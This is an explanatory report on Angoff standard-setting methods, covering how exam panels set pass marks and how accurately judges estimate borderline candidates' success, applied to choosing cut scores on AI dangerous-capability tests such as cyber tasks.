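Hambleton and Plake (1995), in *Using an Extended Angoff Procedure to Set Standards on Complex Performance Assessments*, added weights. Their judges estimated how candidates who only just deserved certification would score on complex exercises, using a four-point scale. They also said how much each exercise should count, and how much each aspect of performance should count within an exercise. If wᵢ is the weight of exercise i and eᵢ is the panel's average expected score on it, then

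cut score = Σᵢ wᵢ × eᵢ

The test's organizers must apply the same weights to the candidates' scores. The judges found the extended Angoff procedure straightforward, agreed closely and were highly confident in the result. But the procedure let a candidate make up for any weakness by doing well elsewhere, and given the choice, the judges definitely preferred a rule that was at least partly conjunctive, meaning that a candidate must reach a minimum on separate parts of the test.

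A danger test has a similar problem. A model that reaches the first two milestones in ten simulated attacks earns 20 points, and so does a model that completes five attacks and reaches no milestones in the others. The second model is surely more worrying. Giving the last milestone more weight would help. The developer could also add a separate rule, such as requiring safeguards if a model completes any three attacks, whatever its total score.

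A rule that sets more than one score requirement for calling a model dangerous should normally join them with "or". Requiring both a good total and a minimum on each part makes it harder for an incompetent candidate to pass a licensing exam, but on a danger test a second requirement makes it harder for a model to count as dangerous. Joining the requirements with "and" makes sense only if causing the harm takes every ability tested and someone misusing the model couldn't get a missing one elsewhere.

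The extended version takes more work to prepare, because judges must learn the scoring guide as well as the tasks, and each task may need several estimates. It suits long tasks with definite stages, and written answers, such as laboratory plans, that graders mark on a scale. It doesn't help with tasks that have no meaningful halfway point.

### What "modified Angoff" can mean

Many exam boards say they use a "modified Angoff" method, but readers learn very little from the term because its meaning varies. Ricker lists four changes that go by the name: repeated rounds of rating, data on candidates' results, yes/no answers, and weights. A help page for exam developers, *Angoff Method*, uses "modified" for the percentage version and "traditional" for the yes/no version. In *The CFP(TM) Certification Examination process* (2001), about an American exam for financial planners, the term includes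 later adjusting the pass mark to reconcile expected and actual results.

Judges usually rate the items in at least two rounds. They rate alone first, then see how their ratings compare with the others', discuss them and rate again. The cut score comes from the final round. Ricker cites work by Busch and Jaeger in which repeated rounds made judges' estimates vary less. The extra work can take considerable time. *Standard setting anchor statements* (Burr, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a British medical-school trial in which judges spent 135 minutes on average giving their first percentage ratings and then 137 minutes in a meeting about them.

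Closer agreement among judges isn't necessarily an improvement. Rogers and Ricker warn that discussion and pass-rate data pull judges away from what the standard ought to be and toward what candidates currently achieve. On a danger test, judges could end up basing the cut score on what current models can do, even though the threshold describes a fixed level of danger.

Judges can answer any of the three questions over several rounds, with discussion, but this doesn't remove the bias in yes/no ratings. A developer who reports a "modified Angoff" cut score for an AI test should state the exact question, the number of rounds, any data the judges saw, and any change made to the total afterwards.

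### Would, should or must

On the help page for exam developers, the question is whether a borderline candidate "would" be able to answer an item, but the candidate then gets a point for each item they "should" answer correctly. The two words can lead to quite different ratings. Every new doctor should know the dose of a common emergency drug, but perhaps a third of borderline ones would get it wrong, so a judge might write 100% for "should" and 67% for "would".

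Burr and colleagues argued in 2017 that exam panels should stop asking what borderline candidates would do. Their own medical school had defined a minimally competent graduate as one who meets the standard by the smallest possible margin, which is circular if the panel's job is to find the standard. They also pointed out that the only sure way to identify borderline candidates is by their test results, which don't exist when the panel meets. Other panels asked about "acceptable", "proficient" or "qualified" candidates, but judges could interpret each word differently.

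Burr and colleagues' deeper objection was that the pass mark depends on how difficult the questions are. If borderline students struggle with an essential topic, judges will give its questions low ratings, the pass mark will fall, and students who don't know the topic may pass. They thought judges should decide what *all* candidates should know, based on its importance.

They tested this in the 2021 trial. Fifteen judges, in groups of seven and eight, set pass marks for two first-year medical tests of 100 questions each. Both groups rated both tests by both methods, in a crossover design meant to keep familiarity with the questions from favoring one method. For the percentage version, judges estimated the average performance of students who would just pass. For the alternative, they scored each question from 1 to 3 on how much other knowledge depends on it, how often students will need it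 in the next stage of the course, and how serious a mistake would be. Each question's three scores were added and converted to a percentage, and the average of these percentages became the pass mark.

The importance ratings gave a pass mark of about 53% before discussion and 55% after, compared with 41% both times for the percentage version. With importance ratings, individual rating took 27 minutes less and judges were slightly more confident, averaging 2.02 instead of 1.92 on a three-point scale. The two methods' ratings of individual questions were not significantly correlated, so judges evidently treated importance and difficulty as different things.

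The trial doesn't show that the higher pass mark was better, because Burr and colleagues did not check it against how well the students later coped. All 15 judges were co-authors of the paper, which makes their preference for the new method less persuasive. The two groups also disagreed more when they rated importance. Before discussion, their pass marks differed by 13 points on one test and 15 on the other, compared with 6 points and 1 point for the percentage version.

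The conversion to a percentage is another weakness, because a judge who gives every question the middle score on all three scales will produce a pass mark of 50%, whether the questions are easy or nearly impossible. That midpoint may partly explain the results of 53% and 55%.

Bramley describes a standard as a point on a scale of ability, which is a good reply to the argument about difficulty. The cut score is the score that corresponds to that point on a particular test. If this year's questions are harder than last year's, an equally able doctor will score lower, and the cut score should fall so that the doctor still passes. A cut score based on importance ratings would not change. Burr and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes all items are equally difficult. Their worry about essential knowledge is reasonable, but an exam board can address it by requiring candidates to pass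 the questions on essential knowledge separately.

On a danger test, the case for "would" is stronger. Asking whether a model *should* be able to break into a power company's network makes little sense, and judges could read the question as being about what is desirable, what is expected or what is needed to count as dangerous. Rating a task's importance instead of the model's chance of solving it would also push the cut score in the wrong direction. Suppose a just-dangerous model has a 20% chance on each of ten tasks, for a cut score of 2. If judges rate each task at 90% because the harm is so serious, the cut score becomes 9. More harmful tasks would therefore raise the number a model has to solve before anyone adds safeguards.

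The word "must" is appropriate only when policymakers set the threshold. They may decide that a model must be able to do certain things before it counts as dangerous, or that success on one especially alarming task is enough. They should make these decisions before the panel meets and put them in the description of the threshold or in a separate rule. The judges can then estimate what a model that fits the description would do.

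### Which version suits which test

The recommendations in the table rest on the exam studies and the arithmetic above. Repeated rounds and discussion are possible with all of them.

| Type of AI test | Percentage version | Yes/no version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge | Best choice; ratings must include lucky guesses | Acceptable for a quick estimate if the test has a balanced mix of easy and hard questions | Unnecessary |
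| Short tasks that a model passes or fails | Best choice | Acceptable under the same condition | Unnecessary |
| Long agentic tasks with credit only for finishing | Best choice; use single points below 10% | Avoid; the cut score may be close to 0 | Possible if the testers can add milestones |
| Long agentic tasks with milestones | Use for the chance of reaching each milestone from the start | Avoid, especially if the later milestones are all unlikely | Best choice; give more weight to finishing |
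| Written plans or protocols that graders mark on a scale | Use only for the chance of reaching a particular grade | Avoid | Best choice; allow fractions of a point |

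## Running the panel and computing the cut score

In January 2024, ETS brought together 13 judges from ten US states to recommend a pass mark for an exam for new technology and engineering teachers. ETS's *Multistate Standard-Setting Technical Report for the Praxis® Technology and Engineering Education (5053)* (2024) describes two nine-hour days, including breaks. The judges spent the first day getting to know the test and describing the borderline candidate. On the second they trained, then gave two rounds of percentage ratings for 100 questions. (Wyse's panels, which rated only once and didn't discuss their ratings, finished in a day.)

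*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest AI exercise so far, a two-hour online workshop on five hacking tasks from Cybench. For each task, experts assumed it was the hardest a model could solve and estimated a criminal group's chance of creating working malware with that model's help. Angoff ratings instead concern the model's own success, but the steps were similar, and several things went wrong that an Angoff panel could avoid.

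### Choosing and freezing the tasks

The organizers of a panel for an AI test should finalize the tasks, the scoring and the test setup before the judges start rating, just as an exam board gives its judges a finished test.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, looked at 24 sets of cyber tasks and used two. They wanted sets that resembled steps in a real attack, had fixed scoring rules, and had not yet been mostly solved by current models. Many sets failed these criteria because they were multiple-choice or relied on an AI grader.

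If a test needs graders, the organizers should freeze those too. In *FUSE* (2026), an AI grader ranked 50 responses from a test of harmful chemical and biological abilities in roughly the same order as three human experts did. But it scored them an average of 18 points higher on a 100-point scale, so a cut score meant for one grader would be badly wrong for the other.

If a task turns out to be broken after the panel has met, the organizers can drop it from the test and subtract its average rating from the cut score without recalling the judges.

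ETS ended its meeting by reminding judges to destroy their files and keep the questions secret. Judges for AI tests should also agree not to paste tasks into a chatbot, since a later model might train on them.

### Choosing the judges

HumRRO's *Standard Setting for High Stakes Exams*, a guide to licensing exams, recommends judges who know both the skills tested and people who perform near the minimum standard. Supervisors and trainers usually meet both criteria. ETS's panel was mostly schoolteachers and the college faculty who train them.

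Few people know both the tasks and the AI models being tested. A penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their systems) knows what makes a hacking task hard for a person, but may not know that some tedious tasks are easy for models. Someone who tests models for a living knows how they fail, but may misjudge what an unfamiliar task requires. A panel of 12 might therefore include six or seven domain experts and five or six model testers.

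HumRRO also wants judges to have a stake in the outcome. This makes sense for a supervisor, who has to work with whoever passes. An AI developer's employees have the opposite incentive, because a high cut score lets their company release more models without extra safeguards. These employees could explain the tasks and test setup to the panel without rating, or they could rate as a minority of the panel, with their affiliation disclosed.

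Recruitment is likely to be slow. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues invited 20 people, of whom seven finished the workshop. For the later cyber study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 experts and got nine. Organizers who want 12 judges will probably need to invite about 50.

### Describing the just-dangerous model

At ETS, three small groups each drafted a description of the borderline candidate, and the whole panel then agreed on a final version, which listed 13 things that separate a candidate who just qualifies from one who falls just short. The Medical Council of Canada (MCC) had staff and an exam committee write the description and sent it to judges before the meeting. Davidson's *NAEP Achievement Levels Validity Argument Report* describes a stricter order for the US national school test, in which a governing board approves the achievement-level descriptions before the judges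 use them.

An AI panel should follow the stricter order, because the description contains policy choices. Stelling and colleagues quote one company's cyber threshold, which depends on "material uplift" but doesn't define how much uplift is material. If the company leaves that decision to the judges, each will choose a different amount.

The workshop experts had similar trouble with a short scenario. They asked how good the victim's defenses were, how skilled the criminals were with AI, and how long they had. An adequate description answers such questions. For example:

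> With this model, a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking could break into about one in ten mid-sized companies they tried, given a month for each. These companies install security updates within two weeks. Working alone, the model can usually exploit a published flaw. It sometimes finds unreported flaws in small programs, but rarely in widely used ones. A model that falls just short needs a skilled person to correct it after most failures.

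The developer or regulator should choose the "one in ten" figure. Domain experts and model testers can draft the rest of the description, without looking at the test's tasks. If the description says the model can solve task 4, the judges will copy that answer instead of making their own estimate.

Even with a good description, the judges must work out how the test tasks relate to real attacks. In the workshop, one group thought a model that solved the hardest tasks would help criminals a great deal, while the other thought it would help only a little because real attacks are messier than isolated puzzles. On an Angoff panel, the second view would probably raise the cut score, because if puzzles are much easier than real attacks, a model that can help with real attacks should solve most of the puzzles. The organizers should have the judges discuss this disagreement before anyone rates the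 tasks.

### Training the judges

ETS's judges first took the exam and marked their own answers. They then rated practice questions, discussed the results and completed a questionnaire. The session would continue only if every judge felt ready.

The judges also learned to rate in two steps. They first decided whether the borderline candidate's chance was low (0 to 30%), moderate (40 to 60%) or high (70 to 100%), and then chose a number within that range. This is useful for judges of AI tests too, though they need finer steps near zero.

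*Enhancing standard setting* (Yeo and Samarasekera, 2025) describes a way to give new judges at a Singapore medical school more help. Judges score each question's relevance, its difficulty and how often doctors meet the condition, and a guide converts the scores into a range of probabilities. New judges used these criteria to explain their ratings, while experienced judges tended to keep their own. Relevance, like importance, would be a poor criterion for a dangerous-capability test. It would be better for judges to consider how many steps must go right in a row, whether similar solutions are public, and whether the model can tell that it has made a mistake.

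A panel rating an AI test needs practice tasks that are not on the test. The domain experts can try them by hand, and the model testers can then show records of real models attempting them. After rating a few of these tasks, the judges should see how often those models succeeded.

A short quiz is worthwhile as well. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues discarded two experts' answers because discussions after the workshop showed that they had misunderstood the question. For an Angoff panel, one quiz question should be whether higher ratings make it easier or harder for a model to count as dangerous. (They make it harder.)

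### Rating, discussing and rating again

In the first round, judges rate alone. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues gave judges seven and a half minutes to read each task and make an estimate, and later listed the short time as a weakness. Murray, Quarks and colleagues let experts work in their own time, which suits long tasks better, but making 50 estimates in each of two rounds took weeks or months. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence in that range, and their reasons.

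The order of the tasks can affect judges' estimates. The workshop presented them from easiest to hardest, and some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate each time. Ricker adds that a judge's idea of the borderline candidate may drift with fatigue or exposure to the items. Giving each judge a different random order would spread these effects across the tasks, and repeating two early tasks at the end would show whether a judge had drifted.

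If the design includes discussion, it comes next. ETS showed the judges everyone's ratings for each question, marked the disagreements and asked for reasons. The facilitator did not try to make them agree. Judges could then change any ratings they wished. The panel's average hardly moved, from 64.70 to 64.89, but the lowest judge's total rose from 51.45 to 56.05 and the highest judge's total fell from 79.40 to 75.55.

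Discussion is good at exposing misunderstandings. One workshop expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion. But the two workshop groups talked separately and each settled on its own view, so a panel for an AI test that splits into groups for discussion should also meet as a whole. The organizers should keep the first-round ratings because they are the only ones the judges made independently.

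### An invented example

Suppose five judges rate eight cyber tasks for a just-dangerous model. Judges A, C and E are security specialists, and B and D test AI models. The ratings are percentages from the second round, and **all the numbers are invented**.

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploit a published flaw in a website | 70 | 80 | 60 | 85 | 65 | 72 |
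| 2. Recover a password from a poorly protected file | 60 | 65 | 55 | 70 | 60 | 62 |
| 3. Work out what a small program does without its source code | 40 | 55 | 35 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| 4. Gain administrator rights on a server | 35 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| 5. Find an unreported flaw in source code | 10 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 10 | 23 |
| 6. Get a test file past a virus scanner | 20 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
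| 7. Move between two computers without raising an alarm | 15 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| 8. Take over a simulated company network | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total, in tasks** | **2.6** | **3.1** | **2.2** | **3.6** | **2.5** | **2.8** |

Judge A's ratings add up to 260%, or 2.6 tasks. The cut score is the average of the five totals:

(2.6 + 3.1 + 2.2 + 3.6 + 2.5) / 5 = 2.8

Task 5 deserves another look because the model testers gave it 40% and 50%, while the security specialists gave it 10% or less. It also accounts for about a third of the gap between judges C and D. The testers may have seen models do this well, or the specialists may have a harder kind of flaw in mind. If the task proves faulty and the organizers drop it, the cut score becomes 2.57 out of 7.

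The standard deviation (SD) measures how much the judges' totals differ. The totals are −0.2, 0.3, −0.6, 0.8 and −0.3 away from the average. The squares of these differences add up to 1.22, so with five judges

SD = √(1.22 / 4) ≈ 0.55

The standard error estimates how much the *average* would vary if the organizers repeated the exercise with similar panels of the same size. For J judges,

standard error = SD / √J = 0.55 / √5 ≈ 0.25

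Ricker's review mistakenly gives the standard deviation as the standard error, which makes the cut score look much less certain than the formula implies. For ETS's 13 judges, the standard deviation was 5.46 points and the standard error was about 1.5.

With only five judges, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, from 2.1 to 3.5 tasks. Even this is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the judges are a random sample and rate independently. In fact, organizers choose the judges, and the judges influence each other during discussion. ETS warns that its own standard error probably understates the uncertainty for these reasons. It reports the standard error for both rounds, and an AI panel should too.

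### Two tasks or three

A model can't solve 2.8 tasks, so somebody has to round a cut score of 2.8 to 2 or 3. ETS rounded its cut score of 64.89 up to 65, but rounding up is cautious for a licensing exam and not for a dangerous-capability test.

Suppose the average ratings in the example are exactly right, and success on one task doesn't affect the chance of success on another. The table shows how often each cut score would give the wrong answer on one run of the test. The weaker model has half the just-dangerous model's chance of success on each task.

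| Cut score | Just-dangerous model counts as safe | Weaker model counts as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks | 14% | 43% |
| 3 tasks | 41% | 14% |

If missing a dangerous model is the worse error, a cut score of 2 is the better choice, though more than two in five of these weaker models would then get safeguards they don't need. The main problem is that eight tasks are too few. A just-dangerous model's score has a standard deviation of about 1.2 tasks from run to run, nearly five times the standard error of the cut score, so adding tasks would help more than adding judges.

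The panel should still report 2.8. ETS only recommends a pass mark, and each state may raise or lower it after considering which error matters more. Likewise, a developer or regulator can adopt 2 and say that the difference is a precaution. Shah and colleagues describe a similar practice among AI companies, which set the passing result on a group of tests some distance short of the threshold. Such an adjustment works only if the judges followed the instruction not to shade their ratings for caution.

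### What to record

Professional testing standards, which Davidson quotes, call for clear documentation of the reasons and procedures behind a cut score. ETS's report is a good model. It names the judges and includes the agenda, the description of the borderline candidate, each judge's total in both rounds and the answers to the final questionnaire. It also reports that one of the 13 judges thought the recommended pass mark was too low.

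AI test reports need some further details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI. It asks developers to state which scores would indicate a dangerous ability, whether they chose those scores before running the test, and whether they registered them publicly or with a credible outsider. For an Angoff panel, the record should include:

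- the threshold's original wording, the full description of the just-dangerous model and the exact rating instruction
- the version of every task, the scoring rules and the test setup
- how the organizers found the judges, how many people declined, and each judge's expertise, employer and financial interests
- the training materials, and any results from real models that the judges saw
- every rating from every round, with ranges and reasons, including those of judges whom the organizers later excluded
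- the unrounded cut score, its standard error, the final cut score and who chose it
- the date on which the organizers fixed the cut score, and the date of the first test on the model in question.

Some of this could help an attacker or spoil the test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement about them. The ratings can usually stay public if numbers replace the task names. An outsider could still work out from the table above that the cut score would be 2.6 without judge D, and that the security specialists alone would have set it at 2.4 and the model testers at 3.35.

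## How accurately judges estimate borderline examinees' success

An outsider can use a complete record to work out how much the judges disagreed, but not whether any of them was right. Checking their accuracy requires comparing their ratings with real candidates' results, which researchers have done for a range of exams.

To give an Angoff rating, a judge has to rank the items by difficulty, estimate how often people succeed at them, and adjust that estimate to fit the borderline candidate instead of the average one. Judges seem to be best at ranking the items, though not as good at it as people often assume.

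### Ranking items by difficulty

In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar (1983) asked four test developers at ETS, with 3 to 20 years' experience, to estimate how hard students would find the questions in a multiple-choice test of written English. The developers first trained for 21 hours. In some sessions they estimated a question's difficulty, discussed it, estimated again and then saw the real figure. In others they studied one type of grammatical error at a time. After training, they rated 100 more questions.

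The four judges agreed closely with each other, with a reliability of 0.95 on one half of the questions and 0.91 on the other, but they were much less accurate. Bejar measured accuracy by the correlation between the ratings and the real difficulties, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The ratings needed a correlation of about 0.80 to replace a trial of the questions on real students, and they fell far short. The judges also couldn't explain what made some questions harder than others.

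A much larger panel probably would not close the gap, though Bejar thought it might in principle. In classical test theory, the highest correlation that an unlimited number of similar judges could reach is the existing correlation divided by the square root of the reliability, which here would be an improvement of at most 5%. The judges shared most of their mistakes, so close agreement on an Angoff panel is weak evidence that the panel is right. Some of their agreement probably came from discussing each question before rating it and from looking at a table of the average difficulty of each type of error.

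Bejar's judges estimated difficulty for students in general. Goodwin (1999), in *Relations between observed item difficulty levels and Angoff minimum passing levels*, checked estimates for a whole group of candidates and for its borderline members. Novaković (2008), in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, had seven experts rate two tests for fitness instructors, with 27 and 28 questions, and compared the ratings with the answers of 38 and 46 students who scored close to the pass mark.

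Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining*, used a simpler kind of judgment. Experts had compared the difficulty of mathematics questions, and Benton checked the resulting order against the results of more than 5,000 candidates on each of six British school exams. Hoffman and colleagues (2010) helped their judges by giving them a rating scale marked with sample questions of known difficulty.

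| Study | What the judgments were compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwin | Success of all candidates | 0.51 |
| Goodwin | Success of borderline candidates | 0.55 |
| Novaković, first test | Success of borderline candidates (order only) | 0.23 |
| Novaković, second test | Success of borderline candidates (order only) | 0.60 |
| Wyse, four panels | Success of a borderline candidate, calculated from a statistical model | 0.54 to 0.77 |
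| Benton, six exams | Success of all candidates | 0.26 to 0.57 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | General difficulty of the questions | 0.65 to 0.73 |

Bramley treats a correlation of 0.6 as typical of published Angoff studies. Benton found that, at correlations of 0.5 or 0.6, predictions of each question's success rate from the experts' order were typically off by about 20 percentage points. Predictions that used the average success rate for every question, without the experts' order, would have been off by about 22. In most cases the experts' order was about as informative as the answers of one randomly chosen pupil, and the answers of five pupils were almost certain to be more informative.

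Correlations can also mislead when one test's questions vary more in difficulty than another's. In studies listed by Benton, the correlation was about 0.80 for mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, but only 0.18 for a road-transport exam. Yet predictions for the transport exam were slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 17 points, against 19 for the SAT questions. The mathematics questions varied more in difficulty, which made them easier to put in order. A dangerous-capability test with tasks ranging from trivial to nearly impossible could produce a high correlation even if the judges could not correctly order the tasks in between.

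### Estimating how often people succeed

Judges are mediocre at ranking questions by difficulty, so testing specialists can exaggerate the contrast when they say, as they often do, that judges rank questions well but estimate actual success rates badly. Still, misjudging the overall level distorts the cut score more than misranking does. A judge who puts two tasks in the wrong order will probably rate one too high and the other too low, so the errors partly cancel, whereas a judge who expects too much of everybody will rate nearly every task too high.

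The overall level of judges' estimates is easiest to check for a whole group of candidates, because nobody has to decide who counts as borderline. Goodwin's judges overestimated success rates by 12 percentage points on average, and 61% of their predictions were too high.

Checking judges' estimates for borderline candidates depends on how those candidates are identified. Novaković chose students who scored close to 18, a pass mark based on how earlier students had done on the same questions. These borderline students averaged 66% on the first test and 63% on the second, while the judges' initial ratings averaged 77% and 71%. The judges may have expected too much of borderline students, or they may have had a higher standard in mind than the mark of 18 reflected, in which case their ratings could have been right for a somewhat better student. The students may also not have tried as hard as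 they would in a real exam, because they were taking the tests for research.

A 1993 panel of the US National Academy of Education avoided this problem by using outside evidence of what pupils could do. It examined Angoff cut scores that sorted pupils' results on a national test into basic, proficient and advanced levels. *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* (Shepard, Glaser et al., 1993) reports that the panel ran four field studies, each with more than 1,000 pupils. *Yet Another Report Assails NAEP Assessment Methods* (Viadero, 1993) lists some of the comparisons, which included teachers' ratings of their pupils, separate tests, college-entrance exams and one state's own assessment. In all but one case, more pupils reached the three levels by the other measure than by the national test. The panel concluded that the cut scores were unreasonably high and recommended dropping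 the Angoff method.

In all three studies, judges overestimated how well borderline examinees would do. Three studies can't establish a general rule, but on a dangerous-capability test, overestimating is the more harmful error.

### Adjusting for the borderline candidate

Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test developed by the school district. The teachers made one set of estimates for all their pupils and another for a borderline group. They must have known these children far better than most exam panels know their candidates, but their estimates were not very accurate for the whole group and were less accurate for the borderline pupils.

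This result is awkward for the Angoff method because the usual remedy for poor ratings is to find judges who know the candidates better, and few people would know these pupils better than their teachers. Impara and Plake pointed out that if panelists can't estimate borderline candidates' results, the validity of the pass mark is in question.

Goodwin's judges did better with borderline candidates. Their correlation was about the same as for the whole group, and Goodwin classed 61% of their ratings as accurate, meaning close to the real success rates. If the judges were about right for borderline candidates and 12 points too high for candidates in general, they must have overestimated the gap between the two groups. Judges would make this mistake if they pictured a very weak candidate when they heard the word "borderline", as Chapman fears they do. Their ratings would then be accurate because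 picturing too weak a candidate offset their tendency to overestimate success.

The way researchers choose the borderline group can also make judges look more accurate than they are. If researchers pick candidates who scored close to the panel's own pass mark, individual ratings can still be wrong, but the errors will average out to about zero, however unrealistic the panel's expectations. Novaković mentions that Goodwin selected candidates in a similar way in 1996, so some of the accuracy in Goodwin's results may come from the selection method.

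### The pull toward the middle

Judges tend to rate hard items too high and easy items too low. Wyse checked for this on the four medical-imaging panels, using item response theory, a family of statistical models that give the probability of success from a person's ability and an item's difficulty. The version Wyse used is called the Rasch model:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. Wyse set θ to the ability that corresponded to the panel's cut score, then calculated how often a candidate of that ability would answer each question correctly. This method can show whether the ratings are consistent with one another, but not whether the panel expects too much overall, because the cut score came from those ratings.

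The calculated probabilities were 2.0 to 2.8 times as spread out as the ratings. Together with the correlations in the table, this means that when one question was 10 points easier than another, the panels rated it only about 2 to 4 points higher on average.

Some caution of this kind is sensible, because a judge who can't tell how hard a question is should rate it near the average. But the panels were more cautious than their uncertainty justified. On the first panel, the correlation between the ratings and the real probabilities was 0.56. The best predictions possible with that correlation would have varied 56% as much as the real probabilities, but the panel's ratings varied only 40% as much. Averaging the judges' ratings may be partly responsible. Each judge stays close to the average to allow for their own uncertainty, and combining the ratings doesn't correct for this, even though the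 panel as a whole knows more than any one member.

One consequence is that the hard items and the easy items end up describing different candidates. Suppose a judge rates a hard question, with b = 2, at 40%, and an easy one, with b = −2, at 80%. Under the Rasch model, someone with a 40% chance on the hard question would have a 97% chance on the easy one. Someone with an 80% chance on the easy question would have only a 7% chance on the hard one. No single candidate fits both ratings. (The Rasch model ignores lucky guesses, so it may exaggerate the problem on hard multiple-choice questions.)

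The 1993 panel similarly found, by Viadero's account, that judges for the national test "could not maintain a consistent view" of what a borderline student should be able to do. Wyse cites several analyses of the same test in which judges had pulled their ratings toward the middle. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (2023) used a more elaborate item response theory model to look for inconsistencies within individual judges' ratings.

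On an exam with many easy and many hard questions, judges' underestimates on the easy ones and overestimates on the hard ones partly cancel. On a danger test made up mostly of tasks that a just-dangerous model would usually fail, the pull toward the middle would raise nearly every rating and therefore the cut score. Yes/no ratings would make the cut score on such a test too low. Inexperience may strengthen the pull toward the middle. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* (2021) describes drifting toward the mean as a particular tendency of novice judges, and nearly everyone on a panel for an AI test will be rating for the first time.

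### What the judges know themselves

A judge who can't answer a question will probably think it is hard. Verheggen, Muijtjens and colleagues (2008), in *Is an Angoff Standard an Indication of Minimal Competence*, asked 13 trainee psychiatrists to answer 120 questions from a medical-school exam without seeing the correct answers, and to estimate how likely borderline students were to answer each one correctly. The judges did half the questions first and the rest six months later. On average, a judge's estimates were 9.3 percentage points higher for questions the judge had answered correctly.

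Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern with 45 questions. Judges gave significantly lower ratings to the questions they had answered incorrectly. Verheggen and colleagues add that their result agrees with 1996 work by Chang and colleagues.

It isn't clear how much of this is an error. Questions that a psychiatrist can't answer are likely to be hard for students too, so the judges may have been right to rate them lower. Verheggen and colleagues compared each judge's ratings of different questions, which can't separate the effect of the judge's ignorance from that of the question's difficulty. A better test would compare ratings of the same question by judges who knew the answer and judges who didn't. Verheggen and colleagues suggest that panels might adjust ratings for what each judge doesn't know, once other studies have measured the effect more precisely. Adjusting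 by the full 9.3 points would probably be too much.

Most panels show judges the answers, and Verheggen and colleagues see arguments for and against this. If judges don't see the answers, their ratings depend partly on gaps in their own knowledge, so a different panel might produce different ratings. But a judge who sees the answer can reason backward from it and conclude that the question is easier than it is for candidates, who have to find the answer themselves. The judges would then agree more closely but consistently overestimate candidates' success. Verheggen and colleagues recommend choosing judges who could answer all the questions.

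That will rarely be possible for a dangerous-capability test with 40 varied tasks, and judges can't sensibly rate a long hacking task without knowing what the solution involves. A reasonable compromise is for each judge to write down a plan for solving the task and a provisional rating before reading the solution. If the judge then wants to raise the rating sharply, they should consider whether the task really is easier than it looked or only seems so in hindsight.

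### Different borderline candidates in mind

The psychiatrists also differed greatly in how much they expected of borderline students. On questions whose answers they knew, one judge's ratings averaged about 27% the first time and 22% the second, while another's averaged 69% and 74%. Most of the variation between judges persisted over the six months. Two judges this far apart can't both be right about the same student, though they might each be accurately rating a different one. Lorrie Shepard, who led the 1993 study, told Viadero that the national test's judges were "almost as different from each other as students were on the whole test".

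Giraud, Impara and Plake (2005), in *Teachers' Conceptions of the Target Examinee in Angoff Standard Setting*, found that teachers at cut-score workshops described the borderline pupil in similar terms, whatever their subject or grade, and that these descriptions reflected the definitions the organizers had given them. So organizers can get judges to share a description, but judges may still disagree about what it implies. Two judges can accept that a borderline pupil "understands the basic concepts" and still estimate the pupil's chance of answering the same question correctly at 30% and 70%.

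Novaković found that discussion alone did not make the judges' ratings more accurate. The seven judges discussed every question on the first test and could then change their ratings. Their pass mark stayed at 21 out of 27, and the rank correlation between their ratings and borderline students' results fell from 0.23 to 0.19. On the second test, they also saw what share of all the students had answered each question correctly. They made about twice as many changes as on the first test, and the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79.

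The better ranking on the second test isn't surprising, because the judges had just seen an order close to the right one. They lowered their expectations only slightly, with the pass mark falling from 20 to 19 out of 28, still above the borderline students' average of 17.6. *Insights into the Angoff method* (2016) cites another experiment with a similar result, in which discussion without any test results made judges agree more but brought their estimates no closer to the real success rates.

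### The defense of the method

Some of the best evidence for the method comes from two of its critics. In *Validity of Item Performance Estimates from an Angoff Standard Setting Study*, Irwin, Plake and Impara (2000) examined two working panels for a qualification in financial management, with 29 judges in 1996 and 30 in 1997. They concluded that the judges' estimates of borderline candidates' success were valid. One possible reason these judges did better than the science teachers is that each panel averaged about 30 opinions on the same candidates, which removes some individual mistakes, whereas each teacher made estimates for different pupils.

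Supporters of the national test replied that the 1993 panel had ignored evidence in their favor, such as Kentucky's state assessment, where a similar proportion of pupils reached the levels. They also argued that setting standards is a matter of policy and informed judgment. Mark Musick, who chaired the test's governing board, said it is not "a scientific search for 'truth'". In 1999 the National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* called the process "fundamentally flawed" and recommended replacing it. In 2000 Ronald Hambleton, Robert Brennan and other testing specialists published a response disputing that verdict.

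Musick's argument is right about the choice of a standard, since no experiment can establish how much mathematics a "proficient" pupil ought to know. It is less convincing about the ratings, because once a board has described the proficient pupil, the judges have to predict how that pupil would do on each question, and they can be wrong.

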